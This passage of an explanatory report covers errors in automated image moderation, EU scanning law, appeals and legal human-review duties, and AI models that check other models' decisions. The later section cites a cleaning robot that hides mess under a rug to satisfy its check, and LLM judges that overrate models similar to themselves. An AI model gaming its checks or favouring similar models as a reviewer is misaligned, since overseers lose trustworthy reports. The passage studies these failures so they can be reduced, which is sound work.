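The share of reports that are "not actionable" is a different measure again. More than 90% of the reports from X.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, were originally unusable because they contained too little information about the user. The company then resubmitted all of them with more detail, which made them more useful but didn't change any judgement about a picture. Amazon's 99.6%, by contrast, is an error rate, because people looked at the material and compared it with the software's classification.

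It makes little difference to someone under investigation which kind of mistake led to the report, but the remedies differ. A company can report fewer misjudged pictures by using a stricter threshold or human review. Legal pictures that the software describes correctly will keep reaching the police unless companies or legislators narrow the rules for what to report.

### European law on scanning

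European privacy law normally forbids companies from scanning private messages, but a temporary exemption has allowed them to look for child abuse material voluntarily. Child-protection organisations argue that without the exemption, abuse continues undetected. According to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*, the organisation's reports for the European Union fell by about 58% when the legal basis for scanning disappeared in December 2020, and stayed lower until the exemption took effect.

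Nothing suggests that abuse fell by 58% in those months, so the police probably lost many real leads. If the missing reports were like those in the later German figures, about half concerned crimes. The number of children this left unprotected is harder to estimate. NCMEC's *Data Insights* warns that the number of reports does not measure how common a crime is or how many children are abused. Many reports may concern copies of the same old image, while a single new image may lead to a rescue.

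Opponents reply that scanning everyone's messages is mass surveillance, and that companies should scan only the messages of specific suspects. Targeted scanning would protect most innocent people from false accusations, but it would miss abusers nobody suspects yet, who presumably account for many of the people scanning exposes.

On 11 March 2026, the European Parliament supported a shorter extension of the exemption than the European Commission had proposed, with limits and no scanning of end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. Negotiations with the member states failed, and the Parliament then rejected the Commission's proposal by 311 votes to 228, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online*. The exemption expired at the beginning of April.

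In July, the member states' version returned to the Parliament, which could reject it only by an absolute majority of all members. Members voted 314 to 276 in favour of rejecting it, short of the roughly 360 votes needed. Companies may scan private messages again from 31 July 2026 until 3 April 2028, except those with end-to-end encryption, according to *The “Chat Control 1.0” saga* (2026) by EDRi, a digital rights group that opposes mass scanning.

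The exemption still covers matching and the classification of new images. A proposal to forbid scanning for unknown material received more votes for than against, 345 to 237, but also fell short of the absolute majority. The ban would have prevented false reports based on new family pictures, like the one that led to Mark losing his account, at least in private messages. It would also have stopped companies from finding new abuse there until someone reported it.

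The EU has been negotiating a permanent law since 2022. The sixth round of political talks, on 29 September 2026, ended without agreement on private messages, according to *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* on the German news site netzpolitik.org. Negotiators largely agree that a new EU centre may search publicly accessible content for known and new abuse images. They still disagree on whether authorities may order companies to scan, and on how narrowly such orders must target particular users or parts of a service. One proposal would require companies to submit "search plans" describing their detection technology and their safeguards against errors. A document from 23 September shows that even the German negotiators did not know exactly what these plans would involve.

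## Appeals and the legal right to a human review

When a platform removes a harmless photograph or bans an innocent user, the person affected is often the first to notice. Appeals therefore let a company find mistakes without checking every decision.

Suppose a platform removes 1 million pictures, people appeal 20,000 of the removals, and reviewers reverse 6,000. At five minutes per appeal, the reviews take about 1,700 hours, compared with 83,000 hours for checking every removal. Reviewers correct one mistake for every 17 minutes of work. If 5% of all removals were wrong, reviewers checking them at random would find one mistake for every 100 minutes of work. People who appeal can also supply facts that are not in the picture. The San Francisco father, for example, could have explained that a nurse had asked for his photographs.

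### People who do not appeal

Appeals do nothing for people who never learn of the decision. A platform may quietly show someone's posts to fewer people, a practice known as shadow banning, and that person may think their friends have lost interest. People who can no longer log in may be unable to reach the appeal form or the pictures they need to make their case. Others could appeal but don't, because they doubt that anyone will read it, don't understand the rule, or are too ashamed to discuss an accusation of child abuse.

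Differences in appeal rates can make the outcome unequal even if the classifier treats groups equally. If a platform wrongly removes 1,000 pictures from each of two groups, and one group appeals 10% of the removals but the other only 2%, reviewers will see 100 mistakes from the first group and 20 from the second. Developers who use reversed decisions as training examples will then mostly correct the errors that affect the first group.

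Appeals against removals also miss false negatives. The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, partly addresses this by letting people who have reported a post challenge a decision to leave it up. But someone has to see the post and report it first, which is unlikely when abusers share pictures only with one another.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

In about two years, users in the EU appealed 165 million content moderation decisions to the platforms that made them, and the platforms reversed almost 50 million (30%), according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The right to appeal also covers decisions based on a company's own rules, and such decisions made up 99% of the total in the first half of 2025.

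It would be a mistake to conclude that platforms get 30% of their decisions wrong. In the example with 1 million removals, the reversal rate is also 30%, but nobody has reviewed the 980,000 removals without an appeal. If *N* is the number of removals, *A* the number of appeals and *R* the number of reversals, the share of wrong removals lies between

*R* ÷ *N* and (*N* − *A* + *R*) ÷ *N*

The share of removals that were wrong lies between 0.6%, if every removal that nobody appealed was right, and 98.6%, if every one of them was wrong. Both limits assume that reviewers judged every appeal correctly, so the actual uncertainty is even greater.

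As with YouTube's removals in 2020, the true error rate is probably below the reversal rate. Meta's audited precision of around 91%, for example, is compatible with a reversal rate far above 9%. But the true error rate could be higher if many wrongly banned people cannot appeal, so an audit sample is a better guide. If the company checks 1,000 of the unappealed removals at random and finds 50 mistakes, combining that result with the 6,000 reversals gives an estimated overall error rate of about 5.5%, with a 95% range from 4.2% to 6.8%. At five minutes per picture, the audit takes 83 hours.

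The reversal rate can rise even when the appeals process gets worse. If the platform in the example added a long form and an identity check, perhaps only 5,000 people would appeal, most of them with strong cases. Reviewers might reverse 2,500 removals. The reversal rate would rise from 30% to 50%, but 3,500 fewer people would get their pictures back.

Companies also choose different measures. *From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) found that Instagram reported an "automation overturn rate" of 8.4%, while TikTok reported an "error rate" of 1.4%. The platforms have no common definition of accuracy, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

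Even the number of decisions can be uncertain. In its third report under the Digital Services Act, Instagram reported terminating nearly 18 million accounts, but the EU's public database of moderation decisions listed only 12.6 million terminations for the same period. In the next period, the database listed about 5 million more than Instagram reported. Sekwenz and colleagues attribute such gaps to differing categories and poorly connected records. The percentage of terminations reversed would therefore depend on which source was used for the total.

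Since early 2026, platforms have had to use a common template whose categories match those of the database, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026). This should expose mismatched counts, but finding the error rate among unappealed decisions will still require an audit.

### Outside review without the disputed content

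Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body such as Appeals Centre Europe, which covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. Submitting a dispute is free for users, and a decision takes 65 days on average. After checking that a dispute is eligible, the centre asks the platform for the content, and the centre's staff judge whether the platform followed its own rules. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre may decide for the user by default.

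Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report*. About 12,400 were eligible, and the centre made 10,285 decisions. After looking at the content, it upheld the platform's decision in 1,193 cases and overturned it in 1,714, or 59% of the cases it examined. The other 7,378 were default decisions. Counting those as reversals would raise the rate to 88%, but the centre could not check whether the platforms were right in those cases.

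The centre's chances of seeing the content depended heavily on the type of dispute.

| Type of dispute | Eligible disputes | Decided after seeing the content | Overturned among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform suspended an account | Over 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Platform removed content | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform left reported content up | Nearly 5,000 | Over 2,100 | 63% |

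Outside review works tolerably for single posts. In December 2025, a Czech photographer challenged Facebook's removal of an artistic nude in which the nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. The centre recommended restoring it for adults only, and Meta did so in March. The centre overturned 111 of the 229 removals for nudity or sexual activity that it could examine, so many of the complaints were justified. These figures don't give an error rate for nudity classifiers, because they cover only contested removals.

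The process has largely failed for suspended accounts. The centre asks for the last post that supposedly broke the rules, but Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts. Platforms sometimes said they could not find the content, although the user had provided all the agreed identifying details. In other cases they sent only the user's short profile biography.

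The 35% reversal rate for accounts is weak evidence because it is based on a small number of cases, and the platforms controlled which ones the centre could examine. They may have supplied the content more often when it clearly justified a ban, so the reversal rate for suspensions in general could be higher.

Winning by default may not help the user, because the centre's decisions are not binding. A platform that withholds the content loses the case but can still keep the account closed. Even decisions based on the content often have little effect. The centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three organisations that report hate speech, and about two thirds went against the platform. It knows of only a handful that platforms have carried out.

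Making default decisions binding would give platforms a strong reason to find missing posts, but it would also restore some dangerous accounts because the platform had lost the content. Lawmakers could limit this risk by excluding threats of violence and similarly serious violations, and by letting the platform reopen a case once it finds the content.

Many of the people with the most to lose cannot use the centre, because it does not accept disputes about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material. There are good reasons not to send suspected abuse images to another organisation, but these exclusions leave out users whom Meta has wrongly accused of child exploitation and those whose hacked accounts it has closed.

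### The Oversight Board's first case on a banned account

The Oversight Board examined a permanent ban for the first time in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures*, a decision of 4 June 2026. The case concerned an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers, which had posted two pictures with a bullseye over a journalist's face. The Board found that these were credible threats and that Meta was right to close the account.

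It was much more critical of how Meta had reached that decision. Meta did not review either threat promptly. The journalist had to complain to employees she knew, who had to escalate her complaints twice before Meta found the threats and closed the account. Someone without such contacts might have had no way to get help. An appeals process that works mainly for people with connections therefore fails targets of abuse as well as users whom Meta wrongly bans.

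More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms for submission. Many came from people who said Meta had banned them for child exploitation content they had never posted, that they could not appeal, or that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. The comments cannot show how common these problems are, but they closely match the complaints Board members have received since 2020.

The Board argues chiefly that an appeal is not an effective second review if it puts the same information through the same automated process. It wants users to be able to explain in writing why the decision was wrong, and perhaps to mark a post as satire or news reporting. This would help even if software read the explanation first, because the second decision would be based on more than the picture. The Board also wants banned users to still be able to see the reasons for the ban, use the appeal form,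 and learn what part automation played.

The Board proposes giving "edge cases" priority for human review, especially where a single violation can end an account. This is sensible, but its success depends on how Meta identifies an edge case. If the company relies on the classifier's confidence score, a harmless family photograph with a score of 0.99 will not count as one. The user's explanation would be a better signal, if someone checks a sample of the explanations the software has rejected.

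The Oversight Board issued principles instead of formal recommendations because the case was a pilot. Meta had referred the case itself, and the Board's current rules do not let it accept appeals from banned users. For now, those users can benefit only if Meta changes its process.

### What the law requires

Four sets of rules in the EU and Britain provide for human involvement in automated decisions. They differ in which uses of image recognition they cover and in how much the human involved has to do.

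| Rule | Uses of image recognition it covers | Required human role |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | Appeals to online platforms about pictures and accounts | Qualified staff supervise the decisions, which software may not make alone |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Decisions by software alone that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person | The law forbids such decisions, with three exceptions |
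| British data protection law since 2025 | The same kind of decision | The law allows most of them, but the person can ask for human intervention |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk systems, such as facial recognition in public places and some medical devices | People must be able to oversee and override the system |

None of them requires a person to check the labels in a photo app, which rarely have serious consequences.

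Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires a platform to reverse a wrong decision without undue delay, give reasons for its answer to an appeal, and tell the user about outside dispute bodies. Article 20(6) bars platforms from leaving an appeal entirely to software, but it doesn't cover the original decision, which software can still make by itself.

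The article does not clearly require a person to look at every contested picture. "Under the supervision" of qualified staff could mean that a person decides each appeal, or that a person monitors a system that does. The ban on using only automated means supports the stricter reading. If software alone refused an EU user's appeal within seconds, as some comments to the Oversight Board suggest, that would be hard to reconcile with the article. But the comments came from around the world, and the people who wrote them could not see whether a person or software had decided their appeals.

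Complying with the stricter reading would be affordable. Reviewing each of the 165 million appeals for five minutes would take 13.75 million hours, or the work of about 3,800 reviewers over two years. At 15 dollars an hour, that would cost about 206 million dollars across all the platforms. Very large companies can't plausibly argue that the number of appeals makes human review impossible, though finding reviewers for every language would be harder.

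Article 22 of the GDPR can apply to both the original decision and an appeal, but only if the decision is based solely on automated processing and has a serious effect on the person. A ban that destroys someone's income may qualify, while the removal of one holiday photograph probably does not. The article would not have helped the Dutch driver who was fined when he was scratching his head, because a person had approved the fine. Its three exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Police investigations fall under separate EU rules.

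Britain loosened its version with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which generally permits decisions by software alone, according to *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). The organisation must still inform the person and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including biometric data that identifies someone. A shop whose facial recognition system automatically turned people away would therefore face more restrictions than a website that closed accounts over prohibited pictures.

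The British safeguards apply only if a decision lacks "meaningful human involvement". This gives companies a reason to add a reviewer even if she contributes very little. If her quick approval counts as meaningful, the decision is no longer solely automated, and the person affected loses the rights that apply to solely automated decisions. That person could then be worse off than if no one had looked at the case. The government has the power to define meaningful involvement, and a strict definition would remove much of this incentive.

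Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 14*, those people must be able to interpret and override the system, and must be aware that they may rely on it too much. Ordinary content moderation is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

The strictest requirement concerns remote biometric identification, such as comparing the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, an organisation that uses such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The rule does not cover unlocking a phone with one's face. It also does not cover gun detectors, because they do not identify anyone.

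This kind of rule could still have helped at Kenwood High School, where the principal did not know the alert had been cancelled. If two people had needed to confirm the alert before anyone could act, a missed message would have meant that nobody acted. But the same rule would delay the response to a real gun.

Two reviewers give less protection than they seem to if they make the same mistakes. Suppose each wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their mistakes were independent, both would wrongly confirm only 4%. But a lookalike who fools one reviewer may well fool the other. If half the false matches that fool one also fool the other, 10% will pass both checks. An explanatory passage of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the system's operator to be one of the two reviewers, even though the operator may already have formed an opinion from the alert.

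The two-person rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. These are among the uses where a wrong match can do the most harm. Staffing costs are a weak justification for the exception, because at the volumes in London two checks of every alert would take little time. Urgency is a better reason, since a wanted person may walk away before a second officer has checked the match.

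*Article 14* of the EU AI Act does not yet apply. According to an online edition with the current dates, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, including remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to systems under Annex I, which covers regulated products such as medical devices. As an EU law, it does not bind the Metropolitan Police.

### Whether human oversight duties legitimise flawed systems

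*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies and concludes that they could make matters worse. Green argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, partly because of automation bias. Requiring a person's involvement therefore does little to correct a faulty system, but it makes the system look safe enough to use. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the system can blame the reviewer.

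A further weakness of a right to review after the decision is that the person harmed must discover the mistake and contest it. Green also sees practical limits outside government. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports his comments to the *Financial Times* about Gmail bans, where reviewers have many cases and little time.

Under the British rules, a company can avoid other duties by using a token reviewer, which is the kind of problem that worries Green. The GDPR creates a similar incentive by covering only decisions made solely by software. The AI Act at least addresses the risk that people will trust a system too much, but making a reviewer aware of this risk does not give her more time or better evidence.

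His argument is weaker against appeals. A reviewer who approves hundreds of similar alerts has little reason to doubt any of them, but someone who appeals says the decision is wrong and may explain why. The almost 50 million reversals in the EU show that appeals can correct errors on a large scale, though it is not clear from the total how many of those corrections people made. Appeals Centre Europe's staff disagreed with platforms in most of the cases where they could see the content, so they were clearly not just confirming the machine's answer.

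Green acknowledges that staff have sometimes caught a system's errors. Other specialists reply that lawmakers never meant human oversight to solve everything. According to *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, oversight depends on reviewers having enough training, knowledge of AI and authority. This describes good oversight fairly, but it answers Green only if someone checks that reviewers have all three.

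Sargeant and colleagues suggest that, for decisions with legal significance, organisations should record how uncertain the system was, whether the reviewer agreed with it, and why. They think a duty to give reasons is probably the strongest protection against reviewers approving the system's decisions automatically, but they note that more research is needed on which kinds of records improve decisions. A hurried reviewer could paste the same sentence into every case, though an auditor could at least notice this from the records.

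Green would go further and require a government agency to justify an algorithm before using it and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

An agency can test how well its reviewers catch errors by planting 100 known errors among 900 correct decisions. At five minutes each, reviewing all 1,000 would take only about 83 hours and would measure the share of errors caught to within about ten percentage points. If the reviewers caught only 20 of the 100, the agency would struggle to present them as a safeguard. The test would be a weaker guide to how reviewers perform when errors are rare, because they find mistakes more easily when one case in ten contains one.

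British equality law already requires public bodies to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software they use is biased by race or sex. In the *Bridges* case of 2020, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had broken this law by failing to do so for its facial recognition software. The ruling did not depend on proof that the software was biased or had wrongly identified anyone. The duty starts when a public body buys a system and continues for as long as it uses it. Private companies have no equivalent duty, so a shop could install similar software without first checking it for bias, and a customer wrongly turned away would have to contest the decision herself.

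## AI models that review the decisions of other AI models

Many decisions are never appealed, and only another program can keep checking those as the volume grows. Typically, a small, cheap classifier decides every case, a larger model checks its decisions, and people check samples of both models' work. Platforms are already moving toward this arrangement. Language models answer many of Meta's review requests, for example, and the company claims they make fewer mistakes than people.

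The main attraction of using AI models as reviewers is the price. Paying people 15 dollars an hour to look at a billion images for five seconds each would cost about 21 million dollars. If a larger model could check each image for a twentieth of a cent (an assumed price), the total would be 500,000 dollars. How much the second review helps depends on whether the larger model makes the same mistakes as the first.

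### Scalable supervision

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) calls the general problem "scalable oversight". It arises when designers can check whether a system did the right thing, for instance by asking a person, but checking takes too much time or money to do often. The system then has to learn from a few proper evaluations and may draw the wrong lessons from them.

Amodei and colleagues give the example of an office-cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but put aside a stray phone. Ideally, the user would spend a few hours examining the result, but nobody has time to do that for every training example. Developers can use a quicker signal, such as whether any dirt is visible, but a robot could satisfy it by hiding the mess under a rug. They suggest combining occasional thorough checks with frequent use of an imperfect substitute, and learning when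 the substitute is reliable.

For an image classifier, the second model substitutes for careful human judgement, which is expensive. Supervising a classifier is easier than supervising the robot, because a person can judge most single images quickly. But the paper also warns that safety checks based on trained models can fail silently on unfamiliar data, and the second model is such a check.

### Counting missed errors and wrong reversals

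Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of 1 billion items, or 10 million, and a second model checks its decisions. If the checker misses 10% of the errors, 1 million remain. If it misses 60% because the two models tend to make the same mistakes, 6 million remain.

The checker will also reverse some of the 990 million correct decisions. If *N* is the number of items, *e* the classifier's error rate, *m* the share of errors the checker misses and *v* the share of correct decisions it wrongly reverses, the final number of errors is

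*N* × (*e* × *m* + (1 − *e*) × *v*)

| Errors the checker misses | Original errors left | Total errors if it reverses 0.1% of correct decisions | Total errors if it reverses 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 million | 2.0 million | 6.0 million |
| 60% | 6 million | 7.0 million | 11.0 million |

In the worst case in the table, the checker raises the number of errors above the original 10 million. A checker that misses 60% of the errors reduces the total only if it reverses less than 0.4% of the correct decisions.

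If the company always uses the checker's answer, the final error rate is the checker's error rate. The company can reduce errors further by having people decide the items on which the two models disagree. If the checker misses 10% of the first classifier's errors and wrongly reverses 0.1% of its correct decisions, the models disagree on about 10 million items, which people could examine in about 13,900 hours at five seconds each. If they always chose correctly, only the 1 million errors the checker missed would remain.

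With a 60% miss rate, the models disagree on only 5 million items, but 6 million errors remain. A short queue of disagreements can therefore mean either that the classifier is good or that both models make the same mistakes.

### Errors that language models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. The study used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 13% and 33% of the time.

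Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

A model can overrate other models when it shares their errors. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, this method overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, because it counted a wrong answer as correct whenever the grader had made the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it sometimes marked their correct answers as wrong.

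Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied the same problem with nine models as judges and 39 as candidates. The judges marked written answers to exam questions without seeing the correct answers. The researchers measured how similar the models were from their multiple-choice answers to the same questions, and adjusted for the agreement expected by chance. Without this adjustment, any two accurate models look similar. For example, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time are both right on 81% of questions.

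AI judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. The more similar models were often more accurate, which explains part of this, but the relationship remained for every judge after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

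In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. The finding is correlational, and newer models have since surpassed those in both studies. If the trend has continued, today's models make even more similar mistakes than those tested.

Neither study directly measures how many of a classifier's errors a checker would miss. If two models have the same error rate *e* and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that the second is wrong when the first is wrong is

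*e* + ρ × (1 − *e*)

*SynthAVE* (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of 21 combinations of model and prompt that checked product labels for online shops. It was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. If these values also held for an image classifier and a second one checking it, each wrong 1% of the time, the checker would miss 53% of the first classifier's errors if both came from the same family and 35% if they came from different families. A checker whose errors were fully independent would miss 1%.

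Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. With *n* models and an average error correlation of ρ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

By this formula, the 21 combinations in *SynthAVE* were worth about 2.6 independent votes, though the panel still did better than any single member. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports 2.18 for nine models. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1% of the test. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. A company that trusted unanimous decisions would have accepted all 51. It therefore seems sensible that TikTok decided not to add a second model as a voter when it labels training videos.

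### How human and machine errors differ on images

*Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people make better checkers because their mistakes differ from those of AI models. The researchers used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories such as cat, ship and truck. They trained 13 classifiers on labels from paid annotators, including the annotators' mistakes, and compared the classifiers with three sets of human labels on 10,000 other images. The classifiers were 84.5% to 90.0% accurate, and the people were about 82% accurate.

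The classifiers tended to make the same mistakes as one another, even when they were trained on different people's labels or used different network designs. Human mistakes were less similar to the classifiers' mistakes. People were also more accurate than the classifiers on images where the classifiers had low confidence.

Liu and colleagues calculated how accurate a pair of models would be if it chose the right answer whenever either model had it. One can work out how well each potential checker would have done from these figures for one classifier with 84.96% accuracy.

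| Checker | Checker's own accuracy | Share of the classifier's errors it got right | Share of the classifier's correct answers it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 81.9% | 72% | 16% |
| A better classifier | 90.0% | 49% | 3% |
| Majority vote of three people | 91.0% | 81% | 7% |

The single person was the least accurate of the three but would have caught far more errors than the better classifier. She would also have changed many more correct answers to wrong ones, so letting her overrule the classifier every time would have lowered its accuracy.

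The researchers avoided this with simple triage, keeping the classifier's confident answers and using a person's answer for the rest. This raised the best classifier's accuracy from 89.95% to 92.66%, compared with 91.14% when another classifier, rather than a person, answered the uncertain cases.

These percentages will not apply to a modern platform. The annotators made many mistakes, and the classifiers had learned from faulty labels. Liu and colleagues did not test large vision-language models, and they warn that other collections may give different results. But the study shows that a checker's overall accuracy can be a poor predictor of how many of another classifier's errors it will catch.

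### Choosing a reviewer

A model from another family is a good first candidate for a reviewer, but it is not necessarily independent of the model it reviews. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten models were equivalent to only 3.51 independent ones, and that changing the family, prompt style or random seed used in training did not eliminate shared errors. Family made a clear difference on one of the paper's datasets, but even there, ten models were equivalent to only 3.36 independent ones.

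A company should test each candidate reviewer model on mistakes made by the classifier it will review. If people check 40,000 random decisions by a classifier with a 1% error rate, at five seconds each, they will find about 400 errors in 56 hours. Running a candidate on those errors measures its miss rate to within about five percentage points. Running it on the other roughly 39,600 decisions measures how often it reverses correct ones. The company can reuse the human labels for every candidate. It should prefer a candidate that catches many of the errors over one that scores slightly better on a public test.

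Running this test only on successful appeals would take less work, but the results would be misleading because successful appeals include few false negatives. The company also has to repeat the test whenever it changes either model. For example, retraining the classifier on the checker's answers could lead both models to make the same mistakes.

### Targeted checks on generated video

Even a machine checker can take too much computing power to run on everything. In *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026) looked for the best way to use a limited number of checks on AI-generated video that viewers watch while the system is still producing it. Each video lasted about five seconds and had 81 frames in seven segments. The system had to judge each segment before showing it, because it could not take back a harmful frame once a viewer had seen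 it.

A small classifier scored every segment using the video generator's internal data. If the score passed a threshold, a more accurate but slower model examined the finished frames and decided whether to stop the video. The researchers compared this method with random checks that examined about as many frames in harmless videos, roughly five out of 81.

The first count of harmful frames used automatic labels on 599 videos, 374 of them from unsafe requests. A second count, on 70 complete videos, used human judgements of where the harm began.

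| Segments the slower model checked | Harmful frames shown, automatic labels | Harmful frames shown, human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.25 | 48.6 |
| Random segments | 37.20 | 39.1 |
| Segments the small classifier flagged | 2.35 | 3.1 |
| All segments | 0.91 | 1.2 |

By human judgement, targeted checks prevented 92% of the harmful exposure that random checks let through, and were nearly as effective as checking every segment. They took 0.56 seconds of the slower model's time per video, compared with 1.85 seconds for checking every segment.

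The comparison is somewhat biased towards targeting, because the two methods did the same amount of work only on harmless videos. On unsafe videos, the targeted checks examined 21.7 frames and the random checks examined 4.3. When the researchers increased the random checks to cover 21.4 frames of each unsafe video, 7.69 harmful frames still got through, about three times as many as with targeting. At that level, the random checks also examined 40 frames of each harmless video.

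The human audit was necessary because the slower model had helped to produce the automatic labels, so the test partly measured whether that model agreed with itself. Cao and colleagues also relabelled the segments with a separate model trained on different data. The ranking of the methods stayed the same, but they pointed out that this check would not detect a bias shared by both models.

For the audit, 50 people who had not written the paper judged 790 segments. These were all 490 segments from the 70 complete videos, plus 150 others automatically labelled harmful and 150 automatically labelled harmless. At least three people judged each segment from six still frames, without seeing the request or the automatic labels, and the majority decided. The researchers weighted the results to match the full collection because they had chosen equal numbers of extra segments with each label.

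If borderline segments count as harmful, the automatic labels had a precision of 96.1% and a recall of 82.8%, so they missed about one harmful segment in six. If those segments count as safe, precision falls to 81.4% and recall rises to 87.1%. The audit was small, and at 30 seconds per judgement it would have taken only about 20 hours. It still confirmed that the advantage of targeting did not depend on the automatic labels.

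The advantage shrank when harm was harder to predict. In videos from requests that did not name anything harmful, targeted checks let through 3.26 frames on average and random checks 6.18. When the request changed partway through the video, targeted checks let through 6.63 and random checks 9.66, while checking every segment let through only 1.48. The slower model could recognise most of the harm, but the small classifier often failed to send it the right segments.

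### Correcting a model's estimate with a human sample

A checking model can also estimate how often a classifier is wrong, but the estimate will be too low if it shares the classifier's blind spots. A method called prediction-powered inference corrects this with a random sample that both the model and people have checked. The formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) amounts to

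corrected error rate = model's estimate − (model's rate in the sample − human rate in the sample)

Suppose a model reviews a million removals and marks 6% as wrong. People and the model then both check another 2,000 removals, drawn at random from the same period. The model marks 130 (6.5%) as wrong, and people mark 190 (9.5%). The model's estimate is therefore about three points too low, and adding three points to the original 6% gives a corrected error rate of 9%.

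The human sample alone would have given an estimate of 9.5%, with a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points. If the model missed 80 of the 190 errors and wrongly marked 20 correct removals, the corrected estimate has a margin of about 1.0 point. Without the model, people would have had to check about 3,500 removals to get the same precision.

The amount of human work saved depends on how closely the model's answers match people's. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that the differences between the model's answers and people's determine the uncertainty that comes from the human sample. A model with many blind spots doesn't bias the corrected estimate, but it saves little human work. With very few human labels, the method can do worse than using those labels alone, according to earlier research cited in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust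 the Results* (2026). The correction also assumes that the human answers are right.

An ordinary audit can also show whether the checker is missing too many of the classifier's mistakes. In the example with a billion items and 0.1% wrong reversals, people could examine 10,000 random decisions that the checker had approved, which would take about 14 hours. They would find about 10 errors if the checker missed 10% of the mistakes, and about 60 if it missed 60%.

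Very rare errors are much harder to measure. Suppose both models make the same grave mistake on one item in 100,000, or 10,000 times in a billion. If humans check a sample of 2,000 items, there is only a 2% chance that it contains an example of the mistake. If it contains none, the correction cannot account for the mistake. Having the reviewing model check millions more items does not help, because it approves the mistake every time.

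By the 3/*n* rule, people would need to check about 300,000 items to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. If the sample of 2,000 contained one case, scaling up would give an estimate of 500,000 such mistakes in the billion, 50 times the true number.
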